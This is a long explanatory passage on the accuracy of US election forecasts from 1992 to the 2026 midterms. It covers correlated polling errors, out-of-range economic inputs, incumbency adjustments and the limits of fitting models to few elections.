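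Nobody could have read the forecasts that way in advance, because the line moves. In 2012 the states had tilted slightly toward the Democrats, so Obama could have won with a little under half of the national vote. A forecaster who predicts the national vote perfectly still needs a second forecast, of how the votes will fall across the states, to name the winner. (Forecasts of AI have a similar gap between test scores and real effects.)

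In March, Norpoth gave Trump 52.5% of the two-party vote and an 87% chance of winning more votes than Clinton. Significance's *Forecast error* (2016) credits him with correctly predicting a Trump presidency. But Clinton won more votes, and his forecast of the presidency came true only because the Electoral College went against the national vote. Nine of the eleven forecasts correctly put Clinton ahead in votes, but anyone who took them as forecasts of the next president was wrong.

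State-by-state forecasts could still get the winner wrong. Bruno Jerôme and Véronique Jerôme-Speziari forecast each state and predicted a Clinton victory. Jay DeSart and Thomas Holbrook also predicted one, with a state-level model that gave Trump a 1.4% chance.

### The poll aggregators

Unlike most structural modelers, the poll aggregators forecast the Electoral College, and all favored Clinton. Their estimates of her chances ran from about 70% at Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight to 99% at Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) lists others in between, including *Slate* at 90% and the *Huffington Post* at about 98%.

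The aggregators disagreed very little about the states. Drew Linzer, who ran Daily Kos's forecast, wrote in *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* on Votamatic that every poll-based model's best guess was a Clinton win with 323 electoral votes. Wang was an exception because he gave North Carolina to Trump. He called 46 states correctly, more than anyone else BuzzFeed News graded, but he was also the most confident that Clinton would win.

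The aggregators differed in how wrong they thought the polls could be. The polling averages had Clinton ahead by 2 points in Florida and North Carolina, 5 in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and 7 in Michigan, but Trump won all five states. Linzer found that Trump's margin across all states was on average 5 points better than the polls had indicated. National polls were much more accurate. Andrew Gelman's blog (2016) argued just after the vote that a shift of about two points in public opinion is not usually shocking, but that this one mattered because the race was so close.

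BuzzFeed News graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. FiveThirtyEight scored best across all the states. On whether Trump would become president, its 29% scores 0.50 and Wang's 1% scores 0.98, while a 50% forecast would score 0.25. One election cannot show that 29% was the right number, but Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Wang's, which is strong evidence for FiveThirtyEight's forecast over Wang's.

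### How independent errors produce false certainty

Averaging many polls reduces errors that differ from poll to poll, such as those caused by who happened to answer, but not errors that all the polls share. Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that almost all the swing-state polls had overstated Clinton's support, by 2 to 6%.

A forecaster who combines states faces the same problem. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 23.0% chance in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*. If polling misses in the two states have nothing to do with each other, his chance of winning both is

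0.23 × 0.165 = 3.8%

If the same error shifts both states, Trump wins Pennsylvania whenever he wins Wisconsin, and his chance of winning both is 16.5%. FiveThirtyEight assumed that the states were linked, so it did not calculate the chance as if they were independent, though some of its readers may have.

A hypothetical race with three states shows the effect on the overall forecast. Trump trails by 4 points in each state and must win all three. The error in each state's polled lead has a standard deviation of 5 points.

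1. To win one state, Trump needs a miss of at least 4 points in his favor, which is 0.8 standard deviations. On a bell curve that happens 21% of the time.
2. If the three misses are independent, he wins all three with a probability of 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 1%.
3. Now split the miss into a shared part of 4 points and a separate part of 3 points for each state. The squares of independent errors add (16 + 9 = 25), so the total in each state is still 5 points, and his chance in each state is still 21%. His chance of winning all three rises to about 8%.
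4. If the whole miss is shared, he wins all three states or none, and his chance is 21%.

| Shared error | Separate error in each state | Trump wins a given state | Trump wins all three | Clinton wins the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 21% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 points | 3 points | 21% | 8% | 92% |
| 5 points | 0 points | 21% | 21% | 79% |

The state forecasts are the same in all three rows, so checking them one at a time cannot show which row is right.

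Volkening, Linder and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection*, ran this comparison with a full model of the 2016 race. The model treats support for each party like an infection that spreads between states. They simulated 10,000 elections with independent random errors and gave Trump about a 5% chance. When they correlated the errors of demographically similar states, his chance rose to about 21%. An earlier version, in which they had accidentally matched states to the wrong demographic data, gave similar results. They concluded that having correlated errors mattered more than which states' errors were correlated.

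### One number in Wang's forecast

Wang allowed for an error shared across the state polls, but he used a single number for its likely size and set it too low. He explained the calculation two days before the vote in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016). He combined the state polls into one figure, how far they would all have to move in the same direction to make the race a toss-up. Clinton led by 2.6 points on this measure. He then divided that lead by the likely size of a shared error and converted the ratio into a probability using a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution.

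Working through that formula with different shared errors gives the following.

| Assumed shared error | 2.6 divided by the error | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5.2 | 99% |
| 0.8 points | 3.3 | 98% |
| 1.1 points | 2.4 | 95% |
| 4 points | 0.65 | 72% |
| 5 points | 0.52 | 68% |

Wang had assumed an error of less than one point and gave Clinton a 98 or 99% chance of winning. He acknowledged that 1.1 points was more reasonable but declined to change the calculation so close to the vote. By his later estimate, FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about 4 points. Its lead for Clinton was very similar to his, so the assumed error accounts for the whole difference between 99% and about 70%. The morning after the election, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had misjudged the size of the shared error "by a factor of five".

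Wang had reasons for his figure, since his method had typically missed by only 0.6 points in the previous six presidential elections, and he could see no precedent for a 5-point error in all the state polls against the front-runner. But six elections provide little evidence about rare errors. He also explained to a reader on the Princeton Election Consortium site that he had set the shared error at 3 points in the summer and let it shrink as the election approached. That makes sense for changes of opinion, because voters have less time left to change their minds, but not for a flaw in how pollsters reach voters, which can be as large on the last day as in July.

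Forecasters also cannot find such a flaw by studying the polls more carefully. Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, point out that polls from one campaign cannot reveal the size of an error common to all of them. If every poll overestimates Clinton by 3 points, the polls agree with one another as closely as if they were all correct. Forecasters have to estimate the likely size of the error from past elections or from another source of information about the current one.

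Fundamentals are one such source. Linzer's model began with them, and in May they gave Clinton about a 35% chance of winning. The model shifted to polls as they accumulated, and her chance rose to 65% by July and 96% after the first debate. Linzer noted afterwards that the fundamentals had predicted the national vote very closely.

Combining forecasts did not remove the shared error either. PollyVote averages six kinds of forecast because their errors should partly cancel. In 2016 five of the six overestimated Clinton, and only the structural models underestimated her. Political scientists on its expert panel made 77 forecasts in the last 100 days, and 75 of them overestimated her. Over that period PollyVote missed by an average of 1.9 points, almost twice its usual error.

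### The move to electoral votes

After 2016, several structural modelers switched from predicting the national vote to predicting electoral votes. Seven models in the 2020 *PS* collection predicted electoral votes. Abramowitz, for example, replaced his national vote forecast with his net-approval equation, which had a standard error of about 92 electoral votes.

That error is so large partly because electoral votes are harder to predict than the national vote. In 2012 Mitt Romney won 48.0% of the two-party vote and 206 electoral votes. In 2016 Trump won 48.9% and 304. Because most states are winner-take-all, a gain of less than one point in the national vote came with 98 more electoral votes. An equation fitted to national totals cannot predict which states will be close. A forecast of electoral votes therefore addresses the right question, who will win, but if it reflects the real uncertainty,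 its answer is often vague.

The alternative is to model every state and the links between them. *The Economist* did this in 2020, with a model that combined state polls, national polls and fundamentals. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and there have been far too few elections to estimate how closely each pair moves together, so the modelers had to make strong assumptions. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2021) recounts that some of their first choices were flawed and that they noticed some of the errors only after the forecast had gone live. They had to restart the model and explain the changes publicly.

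Han and colleagues later ran the model on the 2016 campaign, when the fundamentals implied a tight race and the polls had Clinton well ahead. The links between states affect how easily the model can move them all toward the polls at once. Its forecasters based those links three-quarters on demographic similarity and one-quarter on a uniform national swing. Han and colleagues call that weighting a rule of thumb and write that nobody has systematically validated the way the model links the states.

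## When the economy and the voters changed: forecasts from 2020 to 2026

An equation fitted to past elections can stop working in two ways. First, it may receive an out-of-range input, meaning a predictor value far from any in the data used to fit it. The equation may describe ordinary years well, but no past election shows what happens at that value. Second, the relationship itself may change, so that voters react more weakly, more strongly or even in the opposite direction to conditions that look ordinary. The 2020 pandemic produced a more extreme out-of-range input than any election modeler had faced. Polarization, the hardening of voters' loyalty to one party and dislike of the other, is the cause usually proposed for a changed relationship, and the midterm elections of November 2026 put that explanation to the test.

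### An economy shrinking at 32% a year

In the spring of 2020 much of the American economy shut down to slow the spread of COVID-19, and output fell by 9.5% between the first quarter and the second. Statisticians usually quote quarterly growth at an annual rate, the change that four such quarters in a row would produce. At that rate, a 9.5% fall becomes a fall of about 33% (0.905⁴ = 0.67), and the revised figure at the end of August was −31.7%. James Campbell, whose models use second-quarter growth, pointed out in his forecast for the Center for Politics (2020) that second-quarter growth had been positive in every election year since 1948 except 1980. The median across those election years was 3.3%.

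The political scientist Seth Masket (2020) put the first release of the data into simple regressions on the day it came out. One used growth between the first and second quarters, presidential approval, whether the president was running, and whether the country was at war. It gave Trump 31% of the two-party vote. A similar equation that measured growth from the end of 2019 gave him 39%. The two explained 69% and 65% of the variation in elections from 1948 to 2016, so there was little reason to prefer either based on past elections, but their forecasts for 2020 differed by 8 points. Masket was highly skeptical of both. Even 39% would have put Trump level with Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972, two of the worst losers of the century. Trump received about 47.8%.

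The arithmetic of regression explains part of the trouble. For an equation with one predictor, the standard error of a forecast is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − m)² / S)

where s is the typical size of the equation's misses, n is the number of past elections, x is this year's value of the predictor, m is the average of its past values, and S is the sum of the squared distances of those past values from m. The last term is tiny in a normal year and grows with the square of the distance from normal. Suppose there are 17 past elections, with average growth of 3%, a standard deviation of 3 points and a typical miss of 3 points. S is then 144.

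| Growth this year | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1 points |
| −3% | 3.4 points |
| −32% | 9.3 points |

In the last row a 95% interval reaches almost 20 points either way, which covers any result a presidential election could plausibly have. And the formula is optimistic, because it assumes that the line stays straight all the way from −3% to −32%, where there are no elections to check it. If each extra point of decline costs the president fewer votes than the one before, the forecast will be too low as well as imprecise. (AI forecasters would have the same difficulty if growth in compute left the range of their data.)

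Campbell's equations already treated any growth rate below −3% as −3%, because he assumed that voters' punishment of a weak economy peaks there. This limit had applied only once before, in 1980, so it rested more on judgment than on data. With the limit, his main equation gave Biden 56%. With growth set to a politically neutral 2.5%, the same equation gave Trump 49.1%. Those two figures imply that each point of growth was worth roughly 0.9 points of the vote. At that rate, the equation without the limit would have given Trump about 17%.

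Campbell published the near tie as his forecast. It overestimated Trump by 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the version, while the capped equation underestimated him by 3.8.

### Whether voters blamed the president

Campbell chose the neutral setting because he thought hardly anyone would hold Trump responsible for the economic collapse. Both parties had supported the shutdown, and the economy had been healthy before it. He also pointed to polls in which Trump's approval rating was about 45%, close to the neutral point, and 50% of the public approved of his handling of the economy. Voters who blamed him for a collapse of that size should have rated him much lower.

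Masket assumed the opposite, that voters reward or punish a president for economic conditions whatever their cause, though he called 2020 a weird year and was not sure. Alan Abramowitz agreed with Campbell and removed the economy from his model.

Campbell's equation gave Trump 49.1% if voters ignored the economy and 44% if they blamed him for it in full, up to the −3% limit. He got 47.8%, about a quarter of the way from no blame to full blame. This suggests that voters blamed him in part, but the 1.3-point gap between the result and the no-blame forecast is smaller than the equation's average error of 1.6 points in earlier elections (leaving out 2008).

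State-by-state forecasts suggest that voters did partly blame Trump for the economy. Bruno Jérôme and his colleagues kept the economy in their model, measured as the rise in each state's unemployment rate over Trump's term, which averaged 7.6 points. Their forecast came within two electoral votes of the result. In a later version of the model, each point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party in a state by 0.23 points, so the whole rise would have reduced Trump's share by less than 2 points. This is weak confirmation, since the later version includes the 2020 results in its data, but it does show how much a forecast depends on the choice of economic measure. The four-year rise in unemployment was large but still usable in a model, whereas annualizing growth in one terrible quarter implied a depression that never happened. Forecasts of third-quarter growth already ranged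 from about 19% to more than 30%.

### Seven forecasts and their average

In a review for Sabato's Crystal Ball, Abramowitz found that the ten forecasts of the 2020 national vote published in *PS* averaged 47.9% for Trump, almost exactly right. The seven Electoral College forecasts averaged 237 votes for him, and he won 232. Several individual forecasts, however, were very inaccurate.

| Forecast | What it relied on | Trump's predicted electoral votes | Miss |
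|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | Popularity and economic growth | 68 | −164 |
| Seventh forecast, worked out from the average | | about 186 | about −46 |
| Abramowitz | Net approval | 219 | −13 |
| Jérôme and colleagues | State unemployment, approval and past votes | 230 | −2 |
| Enns and Lagodny | State approval and state economies | 248 | +16 |
| Murr and Lewis-Beck | Whom citizens expected to win | 346 | +114 |
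| Norpoth | Early primaries | 362 | +130 |
| Average | | 237 | +5 |

The seven forecasts missed by an average of about 69 electoral votes. Their mean came out close because the Lewis-Beck and Tien forecast was far too low and two others were far too high. Without the Lewis-Beck and Tien forecast, the mean would have been 265, and without Norpoth's it would have been 216. If the errors had been independent and of the same typical size, the mean of seven forecasts would usually miss by about 35 electoral votes and would come within 5 only about one time in nine.

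The large errors had different causes, so nothing ensured that they would cancel out. Abramowitz blames the low forecasts for Trump on models that included the recession without adjustment. The Murr and Lewis-Beck forecast used surveys of who people thought would win, and Abramowitz suspects that people simply expect presidents to be re-elected. Helmut Norpoth's model treated Biden's poor start in the primaries as a sign that he would struggle to unite his party, but he united it easily. Michael Lewis-Beck contributed to two of the forecasts, which missed by more than 100 electoral votes in opposite directions.

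This differs from 2016, when most of the polls had the same error and averaging could not remove it. In 2020 the models made very different assumptions about an unfamiliar situation, and their average was close to the result by luck. Someone who had to pick one of the seven in advance, such as a campaign or an investor, had a three-in-seven chance of being wrong by more than 100.

Brad Lockerbie's forecast of the national vote was also far off. His model, which uses people's expectations of their own finances a year ahead, predicted that Trump would win by more than 10 points and overestimated his share by more than 7 points. These expectations may be a poor measure of how much voters blame the incumbent during a sudden economic collapse, when many people expect things to get better.

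### Polarization and the weight of the economy

Trump's approval rating stayed within a 14-point range during his first term, compared with a 44-point range during George W. Bush's. Many people conclude from figures like these that most voters now have fixed opinions, and that the economy and the president's record matter less than before.

A model can still be sound when approval varies within a narrow range. In Abramowitz's 2020 equation, each point of net approval changes the forecast by 4.7 electoral votes. If disapproval mirrors approval, a 14-point range in approval is a 28-point range in net approval, which moves the forecast by up to 132 electoral votes. Bush's range would have moved it by more than 400 under the same equation, because his approval varied more. The relationship itself would have changed only if a point of approval or growth now corresponded to a different number of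 votes.

The link between the economy and approval is more likely to have weakened than the link between approval and votes. If partisans rate the president the same way in good times and bad, approval will still predict their votes, but growth will not predict approval. That fits 2020, when an equation using only approval missed by 13 electoral votes and one that also used growth missed by 164. This possibility also undermines Campbell's test of whether voters blamed Trump for the shutdown. Trump's steady 45% approval rating may mean that voters excused him, or that most of them would have given the same answer whatever the economy did. The 2020 election alone cannot separate these explanations, because it combined growth outside the range of earlier elections with a polarized public.

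The 2022 midterms looked like better evidence. All 435 seats in the House of Representatives are up for election at the midterms, halfway through a president's term, and his party nearly always loses some. RealClearWire's *Will 2026 be a normal midterm* (2026) lists eight midterms since 1926 in which the president's party did well. The president was very popular in seven of them. The exception was 2022, when Biden's approval was 40% and the Democrats lost only nine seats.

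In an early 2026 post in his newsletter, smotus, Masket plots income growth against House seats for every midterm since 1950 and calls 2022 a "huge outlier". Including 2022 in his midterm equation makes the line relating the economy to seats much flatter. But Americans lost more purchasing power in 2022 than in any other year on his chart, so the income figure was again outside the range of the earlier data. He also mentions explanations outside the model, including Trump's prominence in the campaign and the Supreme Court's decision that June to end the constitutional right to abortion.

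Some changed relationships are easier to measure. In *Understanding Biden's Exit and the 2024 Election*, Enns, Colner and colleagues (2024) use data from 50 states in each election to test a term for Southern states, which used to vote more Republican than their past results implied. The term adds nothing to the fit in recent elections, so they dropped it. Abramowitz reports in *Generic Ballot Model Gives Democrats Strong Chance to Take Back House* that voting for the Senate has also moved closer to voting for president. The correlation between a state's Republican vote for the Senate in 2022 and for president in 2020 was 0.96, and 34 of 35 states elected a senator from the party that had carried the state in 2020.

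According to Silver Bulletin's *FLIPR midterms model methodology*, strong partisanship leaves less room for races to shift between August and November, and Nate Silver's 2026 model now allows for this.

### 2024: which candidate is the incumbent?

Biden withdrew four days after the deadline for the *PS* collection of 2024 forecasts. The contributors had set up their models for a president running again, and the editors let them revise. The contributors then had to decide how an equation should treat a vice president who inherits the nomination in July.

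Most models distinguish in some way between a president seeking re-election and another candidate from the same party. Campbell's gives a candidate who isn't the president half the credit or blame for the economy. In the 2024 version of the Jérôme group's state-by-state model, an approval rating of 50% is worth 6.6 points to a president seeking re-election and 3.5 points to another candidate from the same party. That version gave Biden 322 electoral votes and Harris 197. A version with fewer predictors gave Biden 206 and Harris 184. Harris won 226. The estimated loss from replacing Biden was therefore 125 electoral votes in one version and 22 in the other. The group's data begin in 1980 and include only four earlier elections in which the president's party ran someone else. In none of those had a president withdrawn during the summer.

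To account for the change, Enns and colleagues instead measured how much more or less popular Harris was than Biden in the same surveys and added the difference to Biden's approval in every state. They tested this adjustment on the two earlier vice presidents in their data who had run for president, George H. W. Bush in 1988 and Al Gore in 2000. It cut the number of states the model got wrong from eight to seven in 1988 and from ten to six in 2000. Two elections are not much of a test, but the researchers had decided in advance to use the adjustment only if it improved those forecasts.

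Their forecast, made 100 days before the election, predicted that Harris would get 49.7% of the two-party vote and put Trump's chance of winning at slightly less than three in four. She got 49.2%, and Trump won the Electoral College by 312 to 226.

Of the collection's eight Electoral College forecasts, five predicted that Trump would win and three that Harris would. The contributors divided almost evenly on the national popular vote. On average, they predicted that Trump would win the presidency without winning the popular vote, as he had in 2016, but he won both.

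Lockerbie's forecast of the 2024 vote was the closest, giving Harris 49.1%. His university, East Carolina, announced on its web page *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast* that he had "nailed it again". The same approach missed by 0.7 points in 2016, more than 7 in 2020, and 0.1 in 2024. Its success in 2024 does not show that it will avoid another miss as large as 2020's.

A congressional forecast did just as well that year without using polls or economic data. *A Political History Forecast of the 2024 US Congressional Elections* (Lewis-Beck and Quinlan, 2024) uses facts such as which party controls the federal government and how many governors it has. It predicted 215 Democratic seats in the House and 46 in the Senate, and the Democrats won 215 and 47. This accuracy was also partly luck, because the House model typically misses by 12 to 14 seats. In 2022 it overestimated Democratic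 losses, as did Lockerbie's model and Tien and Lewis-Beck's.

### The 2026 midterms

After 2022 a forecaster had reason to think that a president's party no longer lost many seats when the president was unpopular and the economy was weak. In 2026 Trump was president, his approval was below 40%, and incomes were hardly growing. The Republicans had won 220 House seats in 2024, against 215 for the Democrats.

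Masket's equation for the 2026 midterms was

change in seats = −49.9 + 5.3 × income growth + 1.2 × approval − 0.2 × seats held

With approval at 39%, 218 Republican seats and income growth of 0.4%, it gives a Republican loss of about 45 seats. He forecast a loss of 46 in a May post, *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close*, though he was embarrassed by the number and called it "wildly out of line with other predictions".

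Lewis-Beck and Tien's midterm model uses the president's net approval in Gallup polls and the change in disposable income over six months. The University of Michigan's CPS Blog reports that it pointed to a Republican loss of 28 seats in October 2025. By February 2026 Trump's approval had fallen, and the same equation gave 49. (Gallup's approval series, which many of these models depend on, then ended, a problem that Quinn, Brush and Smith (2026) take up in *Updating the Fundamentals*.)

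Analysts who drew on more kinds of evidence expected a much smaller swing. Republican legislatures had redrawn district boundaries in several states, and *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) cites an estimate that the new boundaries would leave the Democrats with 12 fewer seats if they won all the most competitive districts. Two poll-based forecasters calculated that the Democrats needed to lead the national vote by about 4 points to win half the House seats.

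| Forecast | When | Democratic gain in the House |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Beck and Tien, popularity and income | October 2025 | 28 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien, same model | February 2026 | 49 |
| Masket, income, approval and seats held | May 2026 | 46 |
| FiftyPlusOne, median | August 2026 | 15 |
| Brookings | September 2026 | 25 to 30 |
| Cook Political Report | October 2026 | 10 to 20 |
| Typical final forecast | November 2026 | about 20 |
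| Result, with two runoffs to come | | 45 |

FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave a range of 211 to 253 Democratic seats. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) forecast a result "short of a landslide", and News From The States' *With 2 weeks until midterms, analysts say Dems still on track* (2026) reported Cook's estimate. *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong* (Kellner, 2026) puts the typical final forecast at about 235 seats. By December 3, the Democrats had 260 seats and the Republicans 173, according to *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026).

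The two simplest equations were therefore the closest, within about four seats, but this was partly luck. Masket's equation ignores redistricting, which by his account gave the Republicans around six seats, so on the old map they would probably have lost more seats than it predicted. Lewis-Beck and Tien meant their model to run on August data, and their estimate had moved by 21 seats in four months. Masket's forecast would also not stand out if the Democrats had gained 20 seats.

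Still, equations fitted to data going back to the 1950s overpredicted the swing in 2022 but not in 2026. If polarization had greatly weakened the effect of approval and the economy, they should have predicted too large a swing both times. Swings in House seats have not shrunk over the long run either. The president's party lost an average of 23 seats in the fifteen midterms from 1946 to 2002, and an average of 33 in the six from 2006 to 2026.

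The Senate was an even sharper test, because Abramowitz had discounted his own model there on account of polarization. His equation uses only the number of seats the president's party is defending and its margin in polls that ask which party people want to win the House. The Republicans were defending 22 Senate seats, which alone implied a loss of about five, and each point of Democratic lead in the polls added 0.36 seats to that loss. In 2025 he warned readers not to trust the equation's Senate forecast, since only one of the 22 states had voted for Harris, and thought the Democrats would need a lead of close to 10 points to gain four seats. They led by 9 points in the final polls, at which the equation gives a gain of about eight seats, and they gained nine. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) puts their new Senate majority at 56.

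For the House, the same kind of equation implied that the Republicans would lose 36 seats if they trailed by 9 points, as polls suggested, which was about ten fewer than they lost. The error came mostly from the polls, since the Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points. Political Wire's *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (2026), using a slightly earlier count, calls this the largest margin for either party since 1974.

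The pollster G. Elliott Morris, who also publishes the FiftyPlusOne forecast, explains in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) that the polls were wrong because pollsters had reached a representative set of people but misjudged which of them would vote. Trump won the 2024 election by 1.5 points, but the people who voted in 2026 had favored Harris by about 5 points. So roughly 6.5 points of the swing came from Trump voters staying home in greater numbers. About 7% of Trump's 2024 voters also switched to a Democrat for the House, while 2% of Harris's voters switched to a Republican, and people who had not voted in 2024 broke heavily for the Democrats.

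This suggests how a polarized country can still produce a landslide. Most people stay loyal to their party, but they don't all vote in every election, and an unpopular president's supporters may lose interest. A forecaster who assumes that partisan loyalty guarantees small swings will miss this. Kellner attributes more of the result to young voters. Those under 30 preferred the Democrats by 41 points and shifted more than any other age group. The two explanations are compatible, but they would lead a pollster to make different corrections.

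The probabilities of winning in forecasts of the 2026 House election did not show most of the error. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists final forecasts that gave the Democrats between an 84% and a 98% chance of taking the House, which they did. But the national vote fell outside FiftyPlusOne's August range, a Democratic lead of 2 to 12 points, and the seat count fell outside its range too.

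Forecasting from citizens' expectations failed in 2026, as it had in 2020. In April 2025 Leiter, Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier asked citizens whether the Republicans would lose their majorities. The answers suggested the party would keep at least one chamber, but it lost both. The survey took place 19 months before the vote, and the researchers themselves asked whether that was too early.

### Against a 50% guess

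The table compares the 50% guess for presidential elections with the average of the published *PS* forecasts and two models. All figures are errors in percentage points.

| Election | Share for the president's party | 50% guess | Average of published forecasts | Lockerbie | Enns's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 51.1% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | no forecast |
| 2020 | 47.8% | 2.2 | 0.1 | more than 7 | 2.3 |
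| 2024 | 49.2% | 0.8 | at least 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Over these three elections, the 50% guess missed by an average of 1.4 points. Lockerbie had the closest forecast of all in 2024 but missed by an average of more than 2.6 points, because one bad year outweighed two good ones. Enns and colleagues did about as well as the guess in 2020 and slightly better in 2024. The average of the published forecasts was clearly closer than the guess in 2016 and 2020, though much of its accuracy in 2020 came from individual errors canceling out. In 2024 it did no better than the guess and was on the wrong side of 50%.

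All three elections were close, which favors a guess of 50%. In the 2026 House elections, the Democrats won about 57% of the two-party vote, so a 50% guess would have missed by 7 points. Fisher reports that one poll-based forecast, by a team at Harvard and Caltech, put their share at 54%, which missed by 3 points.

House seats need a different naive forecast, the average midterm loss, because the president's party nearly always loses seats. That average was about 25 seats over the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022. In 2022 this rule would have missed by 16. Abramowitz's equation forecast a loss of 18 and missed by 9, but some political scientists did worse than the rule, having expected Democrats to lose more than 30 seats. In 2026 the rule would have missed by about 20, which is better than the typical final forecast but clearly worse than Masket's forecast or Lewis-Beck and Tien's February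 estimate. Judging the midterm models by 2022 alone would have led a forecaster to discard the kind of equation that came closest in 2026.

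## Too few elections to choose between models

The United States held 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024, and most structural models use between 12 and 17 of them. That is enough to rule out a very bad equation, but not enough to show which of several sensible ones is right or how far to trust it.

In 2012, for example, the forecasts disagreed about who would win the popular vote. *Forecasting the Presidential Election*, from the Center for Politics, lists 13 that James Campbell had gathered for *PS*. Eight had Barack Obama winning and five had his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney. They ranged from 53.8% for Obama to 53.1% for Romney, according to *Top political scientists predict outcome of the 2012 presidential election* (2012), and the stated chance of an Obama lead ranged from 10% to 88%. Obama won 51.9% of the two-party vote.

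The 88% forecast of an Obama victory came from Helmut Norpoth's primary model. In Campbell's *Recap*, a set of postmortems, Norpoth and Michael Bednarczuk counted this confidence in the model's favor. But 88% is only about 1.5 times 60%, so Obama's win is weak evidence for an 88% forecast over a 60% one.

### Uncertain coefficients and a wide choice of predictors

Even a forecaster with the right predictors has to estimate their effects from a small number of elections. In Campbell's *Forecasting the Presidential and Congressional Elections of 2012*, the early-September equation is estimated from 15 elections. It adds 0.59 points to the vote of the president's party for each point of economic growth above 2.5%. The standard error is 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval for that effect is about 0.33 to 0.85 points.

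The choice of predictors adds more uncertainty. Linzer (2014), in *The Future of Election Forecasting*, accepts the theory that voters reward a president for an improving economy, but points out that forecasters must still decide how to measure the improvement. They could use output, household income or unemployment. Suppose they choose among five economic measures and four time periods, with or without presidential approval, and with or without a term for time in office. That makes 80 defensible equations, and forecasters have fewer than 20 elections with which to choose between them.

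Picking the model that best fits past elections invites overfitting. If a forecaster tries 20 irrelevant, independent measures, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is 64%. The American Prospect's *Forecasting Follies*, written after the 1992 election, mentions joke models that "predicted" past presidents from the quality of the Beaujolais harvest or from which baseball league won the All-Star Game. It also criticizes serious forecasters for changing their equations after the fact. Ray Fair changed whether Gerald Ford counted as an incumbent after the 1976 election, and Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice proposed three different models in three elections.

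### Two equations with the same past and opposite forecasts

In an invented example, one forecaster believes that voters respond to income growth, and another believes that they respond to job growth. The two measures have moved together in all six past elections, so a good fit cannot show which forecaster is right.

| Election | Income growth | Job growth | Vote for the president's party | Fit from income | Fit from jobs |
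|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 47% | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 46% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 4% | 49% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| 4 | 4% | 3% | 51% | 50.8% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 54% | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 6 | 6% | 5% | 53% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| This year | 2% | 5% | ? | 47.6% | 52.4% |

Regression gives both forecasters the same numbers:

vote = 44.4 + 1.6 × income growth

vote = 44.4 + 1.6 × job growth

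Each equation explains 86% of the variation in the vote, with a standard error of 1.3 points. This year incomes are growing by 2% and jobs by 5%, so the income equation forecasts a clear defeat and the jobs equation a clear win. Both growth rates are within the range of past data, but the gap between them is new.

An equation that includes both measures gives 50.0%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 55%. The two measures moved together across the past six elections, so those data cannot separate their effects.

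In 1992, Alan Abramowitz forecast that Bill Clinton would win 53.7% of the two-party vote, and he won 53.4%. Lewis-Beck and Rice forecast that George H. W. Bush would win 57.5% of the electoral votes, and he won 31.2%. The American Prospect judged that the two models had explained past elections equally well and rested on much the same theory. It also calculated their margins of error, which the forecasters had not published. These were plus or minus 5 points of the popular vote for Abramowitz and 29 points of the electoral vote for Lewis-Beck and Rice, so both ranges included a win for either candidate. Fair had forecast a Bush landslide, and one Bush insider said the campaign had delayed its aggressive tactics because it trusted a forecast of easy victory.

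The models disagreed again in 2008, when forecasts of Republican John McCain's vote share ranged from 41.8% to 52.7% (Lewis-Beck and Tien, 2012, *Election Forecasting for Turbulent Times*).

### Leaving out 2008

Campbell's model forecast 52.7% for McCain, who got about 46.5%. *The 2008 Campaign and the Forecasts Derailed* (Campbell, 2009) describes the 6.2-point miss as more than twice the model's average error. Campbell has left 2008 out of his data ever since.

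Campbell argues that a forecasting equation describes how ordinary conditions play out over an ordinary campaign, and that an election disrupted by a catastrophe is misleading evidence about those conditions. In late August 2008 the government reported growth of 3.3% for the second quarter. The financial crisis broke in September, and the economy shrank at annual rates of 3.7% and 8.9% in the last two quarters of the year. McCain led by 4 points in Gallup's polls in mid-September but trailed by 7 at the start of October. Campbell compares the crash to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which would have upset any forecast if they had come during a campaign. In his view, a sound model should have missed in 2008, and those that came close were largely lucky.

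This is a fair argument about the coefficients, but Campbell reports that including 2008 changes them by 0.02 or less. Including it also lowers the share of variation that his main equation explains, adjusted for the number of predictors, from 90% to 81%. That implies that the equation's standard error rises from 1.8 points to about 2.5. The equation forecast 52.0% for Obama in 2012. If the errors follow a bell curve, the larger standard error lowers the chance of a majority from 87% to 79%.

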